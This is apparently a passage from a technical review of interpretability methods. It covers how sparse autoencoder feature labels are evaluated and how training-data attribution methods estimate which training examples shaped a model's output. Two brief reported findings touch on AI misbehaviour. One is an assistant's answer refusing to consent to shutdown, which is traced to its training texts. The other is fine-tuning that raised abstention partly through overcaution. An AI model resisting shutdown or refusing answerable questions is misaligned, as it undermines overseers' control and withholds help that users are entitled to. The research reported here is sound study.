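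According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the OpenAI method and the tests by Paulo and colleagues still dominated practice as of October 2026. There are other reasons to treat their scores with some caution. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in public test data that could inflate the scores, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the labeling and scoring procedure.

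### What the strongest examples leave out

Paulo and colleagues found that feature labels based only on the texts that activated the feature most strongly were concise and good at ruling out texts that didn't activate it, but missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on texts from the whole range of activation strengths covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

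Even the examples that activate a feature most strongly can produce a label that is too broad, because they show only cases where the feature is active. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Its earlier label was "third-person singular verbs", which fits every one of those titles. A title with "Loves" would have shown the mistake, but a list of top examples leaves out titles that don't activate the feature. *FADE* (2025) found the same problem in other features that respond to one token in a particular context. Their labels were so broad that texts written to match them didn't reliably activate the features.

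A feature can also have exceptions that no list of active cases would reveal. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which activates a different feature. Anyone who had seen only the first feature's examples would expect it to respond to "state". Smith and Minda's participants were slow to learn exceptions even with feedback, and someone who studies only top examples never sees them.

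In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), a language model read 15 texts that activated a feature and wrote ten similar ones. Human judges then compared some of the new texts that failed to activate the feature with examples that did activate it. They rated 79% of these new texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, almost the same as the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. Someone who predicted activation from similarity would therefore have been wrong about most of the texts that failed to activate it.

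Such failures were uncommon. Of 1,347 features with high automated scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly 80% of their sample, because those features were rare or didn't respond reliably to shortened examples. The problem may be more common among the excluded features.

### People who judge or use the labels

Recent studies in which people judge or use feature labels are hard to find, and most are small. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people named two features of an image model after seeing the five pictures that activated each one most strongly, then predicted how strongly parts of ten more pictures would activate them. This is the right kind of test, but two features are too few to represent a whole sparse autoencoder. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025)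 had 16 students rate whether features were interpretable, which measures their impressions rather than their ability to predict.

Kim and colleagues asked three experts to judge how well labels explained Gemma 2 features. Each expert judged between 85 and 106 features by hand, and they considered 47%, 47% and 58% well explained. The software selected which features to show and often picked ambiguous ones, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole sparse autoencoder. The software also extended each expert's judgments to all 16,384 features, but those automatic judgments were much less accurate than the ones made by hand.

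One of the researchers sorted 233 features into reference categories with help from a language model. Rules based on automated scores identified only 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern, and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts, with the automatic judgments included, identified 67% to 87% of these features.

Reading a label first can also change what people see in the examples. One expert read the suggested descriptions before the texts and later changed three judgments to "well explained". In one case, the expert at first found few matches for the description "missing", then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted". The description may have helped the expert find a real pattern, but Kim and colleagues suspect it biased the judgment. They recommend looking at the examples first.

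In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) let five PhD students explore a news classifier through its features for 30 minutes. The students could test whether their own text activated a feature, which is one way to find where a feature stops activating when its top examples don't show this. But the snippets on the screen sometimes left out relevant context, so copying one into the test box didn't always activate the feature. The students wanted to see whole articles and all the features active in a given text. Kerrigan and colleagues did not test whether the students became better at predicting the classifier's answers.

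Knowing when a feature is active may not be enough to tell how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words related to reputation, even though the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. Explaining such a feature requires showing what the model writes when the feature is turned up.

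## How are the training examples behind a model's output found?

The texts that activate an internal feature most strongly show what the feature responds to, but not which training texts gave the model that feature. Training-data attribution is the search for the training examples behind an output. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million extra training runs, so most methods estimate the effect instead. Researchers can now compute such estimates for very large language models, but the estimates often match the results of retraining poorly.

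### Leaving one example out

Methods usually try to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the loss on a query changes when one example is left out of training. The query q is the case whose output needs explaining, and the loss L measures how badly the model predicts it. If θ̂ is the model's parameters after training on all n examples, and θ̂₋z is its parameters after training without example z, the effect is L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂). A positive value means that removing z makes the prediction worse, so z had helped.

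Influence functions estimate this difference without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The derivation starts from the fact that training minimizes the average loss R, so the gradient of R is zero at θ̂. Giving z a little extra weight ε moves the minimum by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient of R + εL(z, θ) has to be zero as well. For small changes, this means that

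$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of the query's loss gives the influence estimate:

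$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts θ for every input. If the loss is half the squared error, training on the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 sets θ to their mean, 8. The curvature is 1, and the gradient for the value 20 is 8 − 20 = −12. The formula therefore predicts that removing 20 will change θ by −12/5 = −2.4, to 5.6. The mean of the other four values is actually 5, a change of −3. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all five examples. Removing one reduces the curvature to 0.8, and dividing −2.4 by 0.8 gives the correct change of −3.

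Suppose the query is the value 5. With a mean of 8, its loss is 4.5. The table shows how leaving out each training value changes that loss.

| Value left out | New mean | Actual change in the query's loss | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | +5.6 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 9 | +3.5 | +2.4 |
| 6 | 8.5 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | −4.5 | −7.2 |

The estimate for 20 is impossible, since a loss of 4.5 can't fall by 7.2. The formula extends the slope of the loss at 8 in a straight line, but the real loss levels off as the prediction approaches 5. This straight-line approximation causes most of the error. Putting the estimated mean of 5.6 into the real loss would give a fall of 4.32, which is nearly right.

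Still, the estimates have the correct signs and rank the five values in the correct order. Linear estimates like these are most accurate when the removal barely changes the model, such as when one ordinary example is removed from a set of a million. The errors are largest for outliers and large groups, because removing them changes the model enough for the true curve to depart from the straight-line estimate.

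### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation holds only if the loss has a single minimum and training has reached it. Neural networks usually have many sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well, and developers often stop training before the loss settles. The Hessian may then be impossible to invert, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The standard remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. But this changes the estimates. In the mean model, adding 1 to the curvature would halve all of them. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), such fixes shift the target away from the leave-one-out effect.

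Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a small neural network that classified images. The estimates for the 100 most influential examples had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes in loss, even though the network had not converged. This looked encouraging, but they measured the actual changes by removing each example and continuing training from the existing parameters, rather than retraining from scratch. The test shows how removing an example affects the finished model, but not how the model would have developed without it.

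Random variation between training runs is another obstacle. The same data can produce different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples change. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-f)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)^2+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\bigr]$$

Here f is the output after retraining and f̂ is the predicted output. A better method can reduce the first part, but the second is the variance between training runs, which no information about the data can remove. The effect of one example is often small compared with this variance, so even the true leave-one-out effect is hard to measure.

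The effect of removing several examples together also isn't always the sum of their separate effects. In the mean model, removing 8 alone changes nothing, because 8 is the mean. But after 20 has been removed, removing 8 lowers the mean from 5 to 4. This problem is more serious with copies. As with the nearly identical loan applicants mentioned earlier, removing one copy hardly changes the model, even if the copies together matter a great deal. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) object to the leave-one-out target for this reason in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*.

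One response is to add second-order terms to the approximation, which account for how examples in a group interact. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) found that adding them brought estimates for linear models closer to the real effects of removing groups, but the experiments they summarize don't show the same for deep networks.

### Scoring a method by retraining

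Since single removals are so noisy, researchers usually test attribution methods on large random removals. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) defined in *TRAK*. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each half, averaging the outputs of the five to reduce random variation. For each half, the attribution method predicted the output on a query by adding up the scores of the examples included. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs:

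$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{100},\ \Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Bigr\}_{j=1}^{100}\Bigr)$$

S_j is one of the random halves, f(S_j) is the average output after training on that half, and τ_i is the score of example i. The method scores 1 if it ranks all 100 outcomes correctly and around 0 if it does no better than chance.

A rank correlation ignores the size of the predictions. On the five removals in the table above, the influence estimates would have a rank correlation of 1, although one of them predicts an impossible fall. With real models too, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two popular methods to plot them against actual losses, because the predictions weren't of the right order of magnitude. A high rank correlation therefore supports a statement like "these examples mattered more than those", but not "this example lowered the loss by 0.3".

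The test also requires hundreds of training runs, which makes it impractical for the largest language models. Evidence about faithfulness comes mainly from small models and from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

### Learning the effects from thousands of models

The most direct way to score well on this test is to run it many times and fit the scores to the results. That is the idea behind datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Datamodels*. For a given query, a datamodel is a linear function

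$$g(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

where each training example i adds a fixed amount θ_i to the output if the set S includes it. The researchers trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They then fitted the weights to the outputs with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The same 300,000 classifiers served every query, so the researchers could fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images.

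On new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs. This is surprising, since training a deep network is far from linear. The result is consistent with the group effects described earlier, because a datamodel learns an example's average effect across many random halves, which are usually missing some of its near-copies.

Datamodels also showed that, for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the total) was enough to make the classifier get the image wrong, as was mislabeling 35.

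Each of these classifiers took only 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. No one could train a large language model 300,000 times, so datamodels are mainly useful as a benchmark for methods that need less computation.

### Comparing gradients

The cheaper methods mostly use some version of the influence formula. They score a training example by

$$g_q^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,g_z$$

where g_q and g_z are the gradients of the query and the training example, and C stands in for the Hessian. Two examples that would push the parameters in the same direction get a high score. The methods differ mainly in how they approximate the curvature, C.

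Gradient similarity leaves curvature out altogether. TracIn, the method that Pruthi and colleagues proposed, does this at several points in training. In its ideal form, it records how much the query's loss fell at each step that used the training example. These falls, added up over all examples, equal the total fall in the query's loss during training. But the ideal form assumes that each step uses a single example and plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. It also requires knowing the query before training starts. The practical version therefore uses k checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

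$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

Here η_i is the learning rate, or step size, around checkpoint i. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabeled images were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. Finding mislabeled images is useful, but it doesn't show that TracIn can predict the results of retraining. In Park and colleagues' tests, TRAK predicted those results far better than TracIn did.

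TRAK starts by treating the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients. This turns a complicated network into a logistic regression, for which statisticians already have an accurate leave-one-out formula. Because a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to compress it to a manageable length, which approximately preserves the similarities between gradients. It then computes

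$$\tau(q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

where φ(q) is the query's compressed gradient, Φ contains those of all the training examples, and Φ⊤Φ takes the place of the curvature. Q multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability that the model gives its correct label, so examples that the model already predicts confidently count for little. Finally, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues found that it predicted retraining about as well as datamodels at less than a hundredth of the cost.

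EK-FAC keeps the full gradients but simplifies the curvature. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces it with a combination of two matrices of about 17 million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the previous record for influence functions was 300 million.

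Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match the leave-one-out effect poorly in neural networks. They tested EK-FAC against a more local target, the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the trained model would shift if an example gained or lost weight while the model was kept close to its current state. EK-FAC did well on that test, which confirms that it calculates what it is meant to. The test does not measure how closely this local answer resembles the result of training without the example.

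TrackStar combines compressed gradients with an estimate of curvature based on how those gradients vary together. It also scales all gradients to the same length, so a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate every list. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data, without first filtering the passages by keyword.

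### Following the training run

Methods based only on the final parameters can't account for when an example was used in training. Suppose the mean model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training value in turn. Without 20, it ends at 6.1. If 20 comes last, it ends at 13.1. If 20 comes first, the model moves to 10, but each of the four later steps halves the difference 20 made. It then ends at 6.75, which is 0.6 higher than without 20, so the example has 11 times as much effect here when it comes last as when it comes first.

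TracIn wouldn't fully capture this either. In its ideal form, it scores the example 20 only by how much the query's loss changes during the jump. The prediction moves from 0 to 10, which are equally far from the query, 5, so TracIn would give 20 a score of zero. Yet leaving 20 out would lower the final loss from 1.5 to 0.6.

Unrolling handles such cases by following the disturbance through every later step. In ordinary gradient descent, step t multiplies the disturbance by I − η_tH_t, where I is the identity matrix, η_t the learning rate and H_t the curvature at that step. In the mean model, this factor is one half. The calculation doesn't require training to reach a minimum, and it can distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning. But ordinary unrolling stores the parameters at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports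 that the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters.

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In their experiments, it used six checkpoints instead of every training step. With one segment, SOURCE is roughly the ordinary influence function with a specific amount of damping, which helps explain why damping can work. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. The largest model tested had 120 million parameters.

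MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates the influence exactly by replaying the training run backwards. It avoids the problem of random variation by estimating only how this particular model would have turned out with different data but the same starting parameters and order of examples. The estimate is still linear, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. Computing the gradient of a training example takes about as much work as training on it once, so one gradient pass over the data takes roughly as much computation as one round of training. Large language models are typically trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so even a single pass over the whole corpus takes a large share of the computation used for pretraining.

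| Method | Main approximation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | No curvature, and a few checkpoints stand for the whole run | One gradient pass per checkpoint |
| Datamodels | Each example adds a fixed amount to the output | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs, shared by all queries |
| TRAK | The network is linear in its parameters | Training several models, plus one gradient pass for each |
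| EK-FAC | Two small matrices replace each layer's curvature | Two passes to estimate the curvature, then one pass per batch of queries |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients stand for the full ones | One gradient pass, plus one pass to estimate the curvature |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature stay constant within a segment | About six times as much as EK-FAC with six checkpoints |
| MAGIC | The output changes linearly with the weight of each example | The equivalent of 3 to 5 training runs per query |

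MAGIC is fast for a single output but impractical for many. For one CIFAR-10 image, it took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But covering the 60,000 images for which Ilyas, Park and colleagues fitted datamodels would take as much compute as 180,000 to 300,000 training runs, which is comparable to what the datamodels required.

### How well do the estimates match retraining now?

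MAGIC has the strongest results so far. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained the model each time. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

The test may account for part of this gap, because every retrained model used the same random choices as the original, and MAGIC is designed to predict the result of retraining under those conditions. TRAK averages over several models because it is designed to predict the result of a typical run. Still, a score near zero for fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter model is a problem for anyone who relies on the methods that need less compute to explain one particular model, which is usually the one in use.

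MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight has a predictable effect, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train normally for the first few hundred steps and attribute only what happens afterwards. The language-model tests covered fine-tuning, so MAGIC's near-perfect scores have not yet been shown for pretraining.

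Some errors in other methods that follow the run arise because their formula doesn't match the training procedure. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that these methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers nearly always use AdamW. AdamW uses past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter, so an example's effect spreads differently through the rest of training. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW, then tested both versions by removing an example from one training step, finishing the run and comparing the results with the estimates. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they report.

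| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-following | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
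| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new formula was better in every row, but the learning rate often mattered more than the choice of formula. A higher learning rate means larger steps, which make the linear approximation worse. The errors accumulate over the rest of the run, so estimates are also less reliable for examples seen early in training. Developers choose learning rates to get a good model, and they won't accept a worse one to make its outputs easier to trace. Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal that can be calculated without retraining. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the actual errors, so an auditor could use it to identify which scores to distrust.

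*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes an iterative method called ASTRA, meant to improve the other weak point, the curvature calculation. More accurate curvature brings an estimate closer to the ideal influence function, but it can't remove the error that comes from treating a nonlinear response as linear.

Outside auditors who have a model's final parameters and training data but no checkpoints can instead measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, as *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests. They continue training with and without the example, average over several random orders, and compare the results. This resembles Koh and Liang's original check, but it subtracts the changes that further training would cause anyway. On tables, images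 and text, simple gradient similarity sometimes predicted the results well at first but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, though they never did as well as gradient similarity at its best. This approach measures how further training on an example would affect the finished model, which may differ from the example's effect during the original training.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work backwards from the output to the training texts. They train one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then look for the training texts whose loss differs most between the copies. This avoids computing a gradient for every training text but still requires running both copies over the whole dataset for each query.

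Berdoz and colleagues first tested the top-ranked texts by training the model on them for one more step and measuring how much the probability of the output changed. On a small model trained on Wikipedia, the top ten texts from their method changed it by 78%, and the top ten from keyword search changed it by 57%. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 8.9%, about the same as ten random texts (8.8%). However, they used a simplified version of TrackStar, without the part of its curvature estimate that depends on the query, so the full version may perform better.

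One step of extra training differs from leaving texts out, so they also retrained a model trained on literary texts without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples. Removing the texts chosen by their method raised the loss more than removing those chosen by keyword search or TrackStar. This is the right kind of check, and it tests a group of examples directly instead of adding up their individual effects, but it covered only four generated sentences.

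The computing demands of these methods are falling faster than their accuracy is improving. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient similarity and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters using only four graphics processors. Each timing run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, about 260,000 tokens in total. The runs therefore show that a very large model fits on modest hardware, but not that its whole training set can be searched with little computing.

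### Similar examples and influential ones

In the mean model, the nearest training examples can be very different from the most influential ones. For a query of 5, the nearest training values are 4 and 6, but the influence estimate is largest for 20, the value farthest away. Leaving out 4 raises the loss more than twice as much as leaving out 6, although both are equally close to the query. For a query of 8.1, the nearest value is 8, but removing it has no effect because the mean stays the same.

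Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, a training example's influence depends not only on its similarity to the query, but also on how badly the model fits it and how strongly the other examples constrain the model. An example that the model fits perfectly has almost no gradient, so it has little influence, however similar it is to the query. An unusual example can have a large influence because few others counteract the change it causes.

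Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a network distinguish a particular fish from a dog were pictures of dogs. In a model that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, some training sevens made it less likely to recognize another seven. A search for similar images would have missed the helpful dogs and counted the harmful sevens as helpful. Bae and colleagues point out more generally that similarity has no direct connection to retraining and can't identify examples that made a prediction worse.

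Similarity is still a useful clue to which training examples influenced an output. The largest positive weights in datamodels usually belonged to similar images from the same class, and keyword search did well in Berdoz and colleagues' Wikipedia test. Keyword search did less well on literary style, which two passages can share without having many words in common. In that test, its top 20 texts changed the output's probability by 104%, compared with 471% for Berdoz and colleagues' own method.

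Shared wording also played a smaller role in a larger model. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down back to training texts. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a coalition government in Israel. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the answer. One described a man close to death in a desert, watching a snake.

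## Do influential training examples show a person what the model learned?

The text about the man in the desert with the snake seems to explain how a large model generalizes, but nobody retrained the model without that text to see whether its answer changed. Reading the top examples for a plausible connection is a weak check, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stronger check on language models small enough to train twice.

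### A test with known answers

Researchers picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every training sentence in which their software detected it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. If only the model trained on the full corpus learned the property, the removed sentences probably taught it, and a good attribution method should rank them among the most influential. The models used the GPT-2 design and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

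The filter mostly worked for grammar. For example, words like "anymore" normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore" rather than "I'm playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs, but in only 54%, close to guessing, when trained without the relevant sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues then scored about 5 million training sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC). They ranked each sentence by how much higher it scored for the correct version of a test sentence than for the wrong one. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the property. It also includes BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight.

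| What the model learned | Best attribution method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| A fact, corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text | Up to 35% | Lower |
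| A fact, Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

The 86% comes from the pattern where the filter worked least well. The larger models still learned the "there" sentences from the filtered corpus, probably because the filter had missed some, so Sindlinger and colleagues had to restrict the test to sentences that only the full model got right.

Keyword search has an obvious advantage with "himself". The two versions of the sentence differ only in that word, so subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for "himself". The same subtraction makes keyword search worse on facts, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves a search for "France", which finds thousands of sentences that don't mention Paris. Keyword search did much better on facts when the ranking used only the correct sentence. This is also more realistic, because someone investigating an output usually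 has no matching wrong version to subtract.

Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still related to the pattern. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", since both link a pronoun to the boy. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. So a list of influential examples can be right even when a reader can't see why the examples are on it.

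### Why the examples for a fact rarely state it

Even for facts, where a reader would most expect a clear answer, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model named both entities in the fact, and 66% named just one. If a model knows that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, some training sentence presumably said so, but someone asking about Warsaw would mostly see sentences that mention Warsaw or Poland but not both. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

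The sentences with one name may not be mistakes. The filter removed many of them along with the sentences that named both entities, so the experiment doesn't show which kind the model needed. The model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the tested facts, and the filtered model was missing only 261 of these, even though the filter had removed every sentence it could find that named both entities. The test was multiple choice, so a model could do well by knowing which answers are common or which names tend to go together. No sentence in the corpus states that kind of knowledge, so a faithful list of influential examples would look irrelevant.

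Larger models give similar results. Sindlinger and colleagues report that when Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that keyword search was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving passages that state the fact.

Keyword search finds text that states a fact, whether or not the model learned the fact from it, so finding such text doesn't make it the better attribution method. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes Chang and colleagues' influential passages as supporting answers through associated names and relations, without stating the fact. It also warns that an understandable pattern in influential text doesn't prove that the model depends on that pattern.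 According to its summary of other tracing studies, the support for factual answers looks more like memorization, and the support for reasoning looks more like generalization. If so, reasoning answers should resemble the texts behind them even less than factual answers do.

### Different methods show different examples

The training examples a person sees also depend on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 models (seven base models, each fine-tuned separately on five tasks). For each test case, every method ranked the same 1,000 training documents. The methods fall into four families, which compare documents with the test case by gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

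Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embeddings was negligible. Even the rankings from influence functions and plain gradient similarity, which both use gradients, were almost uncorrelated on average.

Results looked better on a more lenient test, in which Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, only shared words and embeddings exceeded 65%. But this test fits a new rule for each test case, and the rule can reverse the first method's order. A method that ranked all the documents backwards would therefore count as a perfect predictor, even though a person comparing the two top-ten lists would find nothing in common.

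The methods also found different kinds of examples. Keyword methods often matched instructions that recur throughout the training data, while gradient methods tended to group documents by the kind of response, such as putting refusals of unsafe requests next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date. Two people who received lists from different methods could form different theories of the same output. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models without the top documents, so their results don't show which list better identifies the documents that influenced the output.

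### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

Removing a training example with a high influence score for a behavior should weaken that behavior. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this prediction on abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their effect on abstention, then took the 1,600 that should encourage it most and the 1,600 that should discourage it most. One encouraging example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because Alice is fictional. One discouraging example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compares them.

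Deleting the influential training examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Across four models, neither change reliably did better than the same change to random examples, and some effects were in the wrong direction. Changing more examples didn't help.

Rewriting the responses worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept the 1,600 questions but replaced each response with a statement that the model can't answer the question. The table shows how often each retrained model abstained on unanswerable questions.

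| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Some of the gain came from overcaution. With Qwen3.5-2B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 74.6% to 63.8% when the discouraging examples were rewritten. Still, choosing which examples to rewrite by influence score clearly worked better than choosing them at random.

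Rewriting responses teaches the model something new, though, so its success doesn't show that the original responses taught the model much. Examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, so a reader could learn from them which topic matters to the behavior. But a reader who then predicted that the model would abstain less without the Alice example, or others like it, would often be wrong.

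A training example can also be encouraging for one model and discouraging for another. The 1,600 most discouraging examples for Gemma3-4B included 12.5% to 15.2% of the most encouraging examples for each of the other models. Rankings overlapped more between models from the same family, with OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B sharing 41.5% of their most encouraging examples.

A whole document is sometimes too large a unit to show what the model learned from it. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced toxic language in a small model to its pretraining documents. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but clearly made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of shared function words and odd tokens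 in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalized about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Singling out tokens resembles adding a feature attribution to an example, since a reader who sees only the whole document doesn't know which few words mattered.

### Tracing an internal feature instead of an answer

Ordinary influence functions trace all the properties of an answer at once. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that replied to a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon. The reply also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. The researchers used ordinary influence functions to find the influential training data, then grouped it by topic. The main topics included legal terms, tax relief and food.

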